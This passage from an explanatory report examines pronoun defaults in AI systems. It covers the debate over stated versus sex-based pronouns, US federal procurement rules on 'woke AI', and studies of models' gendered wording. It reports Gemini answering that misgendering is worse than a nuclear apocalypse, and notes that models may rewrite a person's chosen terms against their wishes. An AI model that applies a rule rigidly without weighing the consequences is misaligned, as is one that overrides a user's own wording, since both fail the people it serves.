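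Software has the same difficulty, but it can store a person's instructions. Someone like Paige could ask for "they", a name, or a mixture of pronouns. Hernandez mentions people who want others to use several pronouns for them, even within a single sentence. A checker that expects one pronoun set throughout a text would flag this as an error, and an editor that made the pronouns consistent would override the person's request.

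## Political disputes over gendered wording in AI systems

Most critics of neutral defaults discussed so far accept that a person's stated gender should count. Many other people think "he" and "she" should follow a person's sex, and some of them regard software that uses stated pronouns as politically partisan. In the United States, this disagreement has extended to federal contracts for AI systems.

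### Stated gender or sex

Suppose again that Carla is a transgender woman. One argument for calling her "she" is respect. People generally decide what others call them, and a colleague can use Carla's name and pronouns without sharing her beliefs about gender. People who favor "she" also regard it as accurate, because it reflects how Carla identifies and lives and matches the attendance list. A rule based on sex would also be hard to apply, because the software would need Carla's birth records or medical history, which a company has no good reason to give it, or would have to guess from her name or voice.

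People who favour sex-based language take "she" to mean a female person, so calling Carla "she" states something they believe is false. They can be polite to her and use her name without calling her "she". They also want clear words for sex where it matters, as in medicine or sport. They argue on free-speech grounds that nobody should have to express a belief about gender that they reject, and that when an email assistant changes a user's "he" to "she", the message expresses such a belief in the user's name. They add that a government whose citizens disagree about gender should not buy software that settles the question for them.

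*Gender Trouble in Language Models* (2025) uses the term "folk understanding" for the view that gender is binary, unchangeable and based on the body. The paper notes that this view is dominant in many English-speaking contexts and that gender scholars have criticised it extensively. Those scholars argue that language affects which genders people can easily imagine. Many of their opponents also believe that wording shapes thought, which helps explain why both sides consider pronoun defaults important.

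Experiments cannot settle whether "she" should refer to a person's sex or follow their stated pronouns. The checkers described earlier would work with either standard because they only compare a text with a profile. If the profile recorded sex instead of stated pronouns, the same software would flag different sentences.

The strength of each argument depends partly on whose text it is. The free-speech argument is strongest when a model writes in a user's own voice, and some people Hossain and colleagues surveyed had similar concerns about editing social media posts. It is weaker for a company's meeting summary, where the company chooses the wording. The two sides also have less to disagree about when the model knows nothing about a person, because calling the supplier's engineer "he" is then a guess under either standard.

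### Gemini and the nuclear apocalypse

In early 2024, people began asking Google's chatbot Gemini whether someone should misgender Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender former Olympic athlete, if this could stop a nuclear apocalypse. According to Gizmodo, the model answered that you shouldn't misgender someone, and Trump supporters began using the question to test how "woke" a model was. Elon Musk, founder of the rival company xAI, attacked the answer that March, according to a Verge article reposted by techyes.

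The critics were right that the answer was bad. A model that treats one wrong word as worse than millions of deaths is applying a rule without weighing the consequences. Gizmodo called the exercise "deeply dumb", since no user will ever face this choice. The episode also has little bearing on the wider dispute, because someone can think misgendering is wrong and still accept it to prevent a nuclear war.

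### The executive order on "woke AI"

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on July 23, 2025. The order mentions misgendering once. Its purpose section gives three examples of AI models that it says put ideology before accuracy, and the third is a model that told a user not to "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The order doesn't name Gemini.

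The conservative activist Christopher Rufo, quoted in The Post Millennial, welcomed a ban on buying systems that "argue that misgendering someone is worse than a nuclear apocalypse". The binding part of the order is more general. It tells agencies to buy only large language models that developers have built according to two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- **Truth-seeking.** Models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
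- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments, unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

The order covers only what the government buys, and it advises hesitation about regulating models in the private market.

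### What agencies now ask of vendors

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out such orders, issued guidance in December 2025. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, requires agencies to request four things from every vendor of a language model:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarises such things as training, risks and test results
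- resources that help users work with the model properly
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

An agency can ask for more, such as the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) or the results of bias tests. Contracts should make these requirements a condition of eligibility and payment, so an agency can end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their policies. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

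The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) contains a full contract clause that requires contractors to test for ideological, demographic and viewpoint bias. Where feasible, they must test with prompt pairs, usually two versions of a request that differ in one detail. If the department finds systematic bias, the contractor must fix it at no extra cost.

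The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, has moved away from the order's language. The law firm Venable (2026) quotes a June draft that no longer mentioned DEI but still banned contractors from embedding ideological judgments. Companies objected to the draft, and *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that the "unbiased AI principles" were among the points in dispute. The version that took effect on October 19 omits the ban, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). GSA can use this temporary policy until it makes a formal rule.

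| Document | Wording on neutrality |
|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | No manipulation in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" |
| OMB memo, December 2025 | The same, without "such as DEI" |
| Energy Department clause, May 2026 | Default responses must not promote or disadvantage any party, ideology or viewpoint |
| GSA draft, June 2026 | No manipulation in favour of "ideological dogmas", and no embedded ideological judgments |
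| GSA clause, October 2026 | "Reasonable efforts" at factual answers, and the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content" |

The Pentagon has stayed closer to the original White House directives. In a memo dated October 20, it told its buyers that compliance was mandatory and gave them template contract language for the principles (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

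### Whether the rules reach pronoun defaults

The OMB memo, the Energy Department's clause and the order's two principles don't mention pronouns, so a vendor can sell the government a model that uses people's stated pronouns, or one that defaults to "they", without breaking any explicit rule in them.

An agency could still try to apply the neutrality principle to pronouns. The order's purpose section lists "transgenderism" among the concepts it counts as DEI, and the principle names DEI as an example of a dogma. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), a summary by the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation, goes further, describing the order as prohibiting models that incorporate or promote such concepts. On that reading, training a model to call transgender women "she" might violate the order. OMB's omission of "such as DEI" makes this reading less prominent, but the order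 still allows it.

The vendor would have a good reply, because the principle allows judgments that the user prompts or can readily see. If an agency gives the model an attendance list that uses "she" for Carla, the model is copying the pronoun the agency supplied. The vendor could also publish its pronoun rule, because the order lets vendors meet the neutrality principle by disclosing their system prompts and specifications.

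The truth-seeking principle somewhat supports a neutral default. If nothing in a transcript reveals the engineer's gender, "the engineer" or "they" fits the available information better than "he". But someone who thinks pronouns should follow sex could use the same principle to argue that "she" is false for Carla. The order does not define accuracy for pronouns, so the outcome would depend on the agency. GSA's clause gives agencies a lot of discretion, because it lets the government test for "other factors" of its own choosing and suspend a model at any time.

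An agency could use a prompt-pair test to check whether a model consistently follows the pronouns on record. It might submit the same transcript twice, once with "she" listed for Carla and once with "he", and check that each summary uses the listed pronoun. The agency wouldn't have to decide what gender is to run this test.

### What developers publish

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is its published rules for how its models should behave, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), also from OpenAI, describes it as a formal framework. The company considered the Gemini question when it updated the rules in February 2025. According to techyes, ChatGPT should now answer that you should misgender someone to prevent mass casualties. That answer covers only the extreme case and gives no guidance for ordinary tasks such as summarizing a meeting.

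The Model Spec also classes some of its instructions as "guidelines", which a user can override implicitly, through context. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing. If a gender-neutral default worked the same way, an attendance list with Carla's pronouns would be enough to override it. This is only an analogy, since the Model Spec's example concerns swearing.

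Microsoft's Copilot help page, discussed earlier, gives a rule for pronouns, but the rule applies only where an organisation uses the pronoun feature.

### "Correct" English and political values

A model can also favor one side's wording without any rule about gender. In *Do language models practice what they preach?*, Watson, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether models associate "correct" or "natural" English with the wording of one political group. They used nine models, all now old: three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series, three Flan-T5 models and three Llama models.

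The researchers looked at role nouns and pronouns. The role nouns came in 52 sets of three, such as "congressperson", "congresswoman" and "congressman". The researchers tested the GPT models on only 12 of these sets, because OpenAI then removed access to the probabilities the test needed. For pronouns, they used 40 sentences, such as "Hayden left ___ computer on", and combined each with 40 names, half of them gender-neutral.

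For each sentence, they measured how much probability the model gave to the neutral word compared with the gendered ones:

neutral share = p(neutral) / (p(neutral) + p(feminine) + p(masculine))

The researchers then put different instructions before the sentence. In seven of these, they asked for language described by a positive word, such as "correct", "natural" or "grammatical". In others, they asked the model to sound progressive, liberal or conservative, or to follow a related value, such as avoiding misgendering or "overly PC language". They counted it as a conservative bias if the neutral share for "correct" English was closer to the share for "conservative" than to the share for "progressive".

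With pronouns, the models' "correct" English was closest to their conservative English. The researchers excluded two Flan-T5 models from this comparison because neither used "they" more often for the progressive instructions. With role nouns, the results for the political labels were mixed, perhaps because words like "firefighter" are now standard for people of all political views. When the researchers used values instead of labels, the conservative side was closer to "correct" English in almost all cases.

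"Conservative bias" is a strong name for this result. In the three Llama models, the neutral share for pronouns was only about 2 percentage points higher for "progressive" or "liberal" than for "conservative", so there was little difference to measure. Half the names were gendered, and a model that treats "he" as natural for someone called John may just be following common usage. One of the progressive instructions, to avoid misgendering anyone, also comes close to asking for neutral words directly. The experiment does show that asking for "correct" English is not the same as asking for neutral wording, which matters to anyone who uses a model to polish a text about Robin.

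In a second experiment, Watson and colleagues varied how openly the instruction drew attention to the choice of words. They published regression coefficients, from which the typical neutral share for pronouns can be estimated, assuming the standard logit scale:

| Instruction before the sentence | GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 4% |
| You are choosing what pronoun to use | 32% | 8% |
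| Use gender-inclusive language | 75% | 7% |
| Hayden uses they/them pronouns | 90% | 80% |

Stating the person's pronouns worked in both models, while a general request for inclusive language worked well in one and hardly at all in the other. For a developer who wants the right pronoun for Robin, stating it is therefore more reliable than asking for inclusive language.

No published study appears to have repeated the political comparison on newer models. The closest later work, by some of the same researchers, is *Analyzing values about gendered language reform in LLMs' revisions* (Watson, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which tested how GPT-4o and three smaller chat models revise sentences for a friend's "About Me" page. Its 14,229 prompts combined 527 sentences, each in three versions with a neutral, feminine or masculine role noun, with nine descriptions of the friend.

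These models were more likely to replace gendered nouns than neutral ones, and they usually chose neutral replacements. That differs from the low shares of neutral pronouns in 2024, but the later study tested only nouns, and developers had trained all four of its models to follow instructions and human values. The models' explanations still reflected the older pattern to some extent. One model replaced "outdoorsman" to be more "inclusive" and "outdoorsperson" to sound more "natural".

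Models were also more likely to replace gendered nouns when the prompt stated someone's pronouns than when it just used them. One model kept "fireman" when the prompt referred to the friend's page as "his", but changed it to "firefighter" when the prompt said the friend used he/him pronouns. Stating pronouns multiplied the odds of a replacement by about 11 in GPT-4o and by about 2.6 in the other three models. If someone like Carla describes herself as a "spokeswoman", adding that she uses she/her may make the model more likely to remove the feminine noun, which could go against her wishes.
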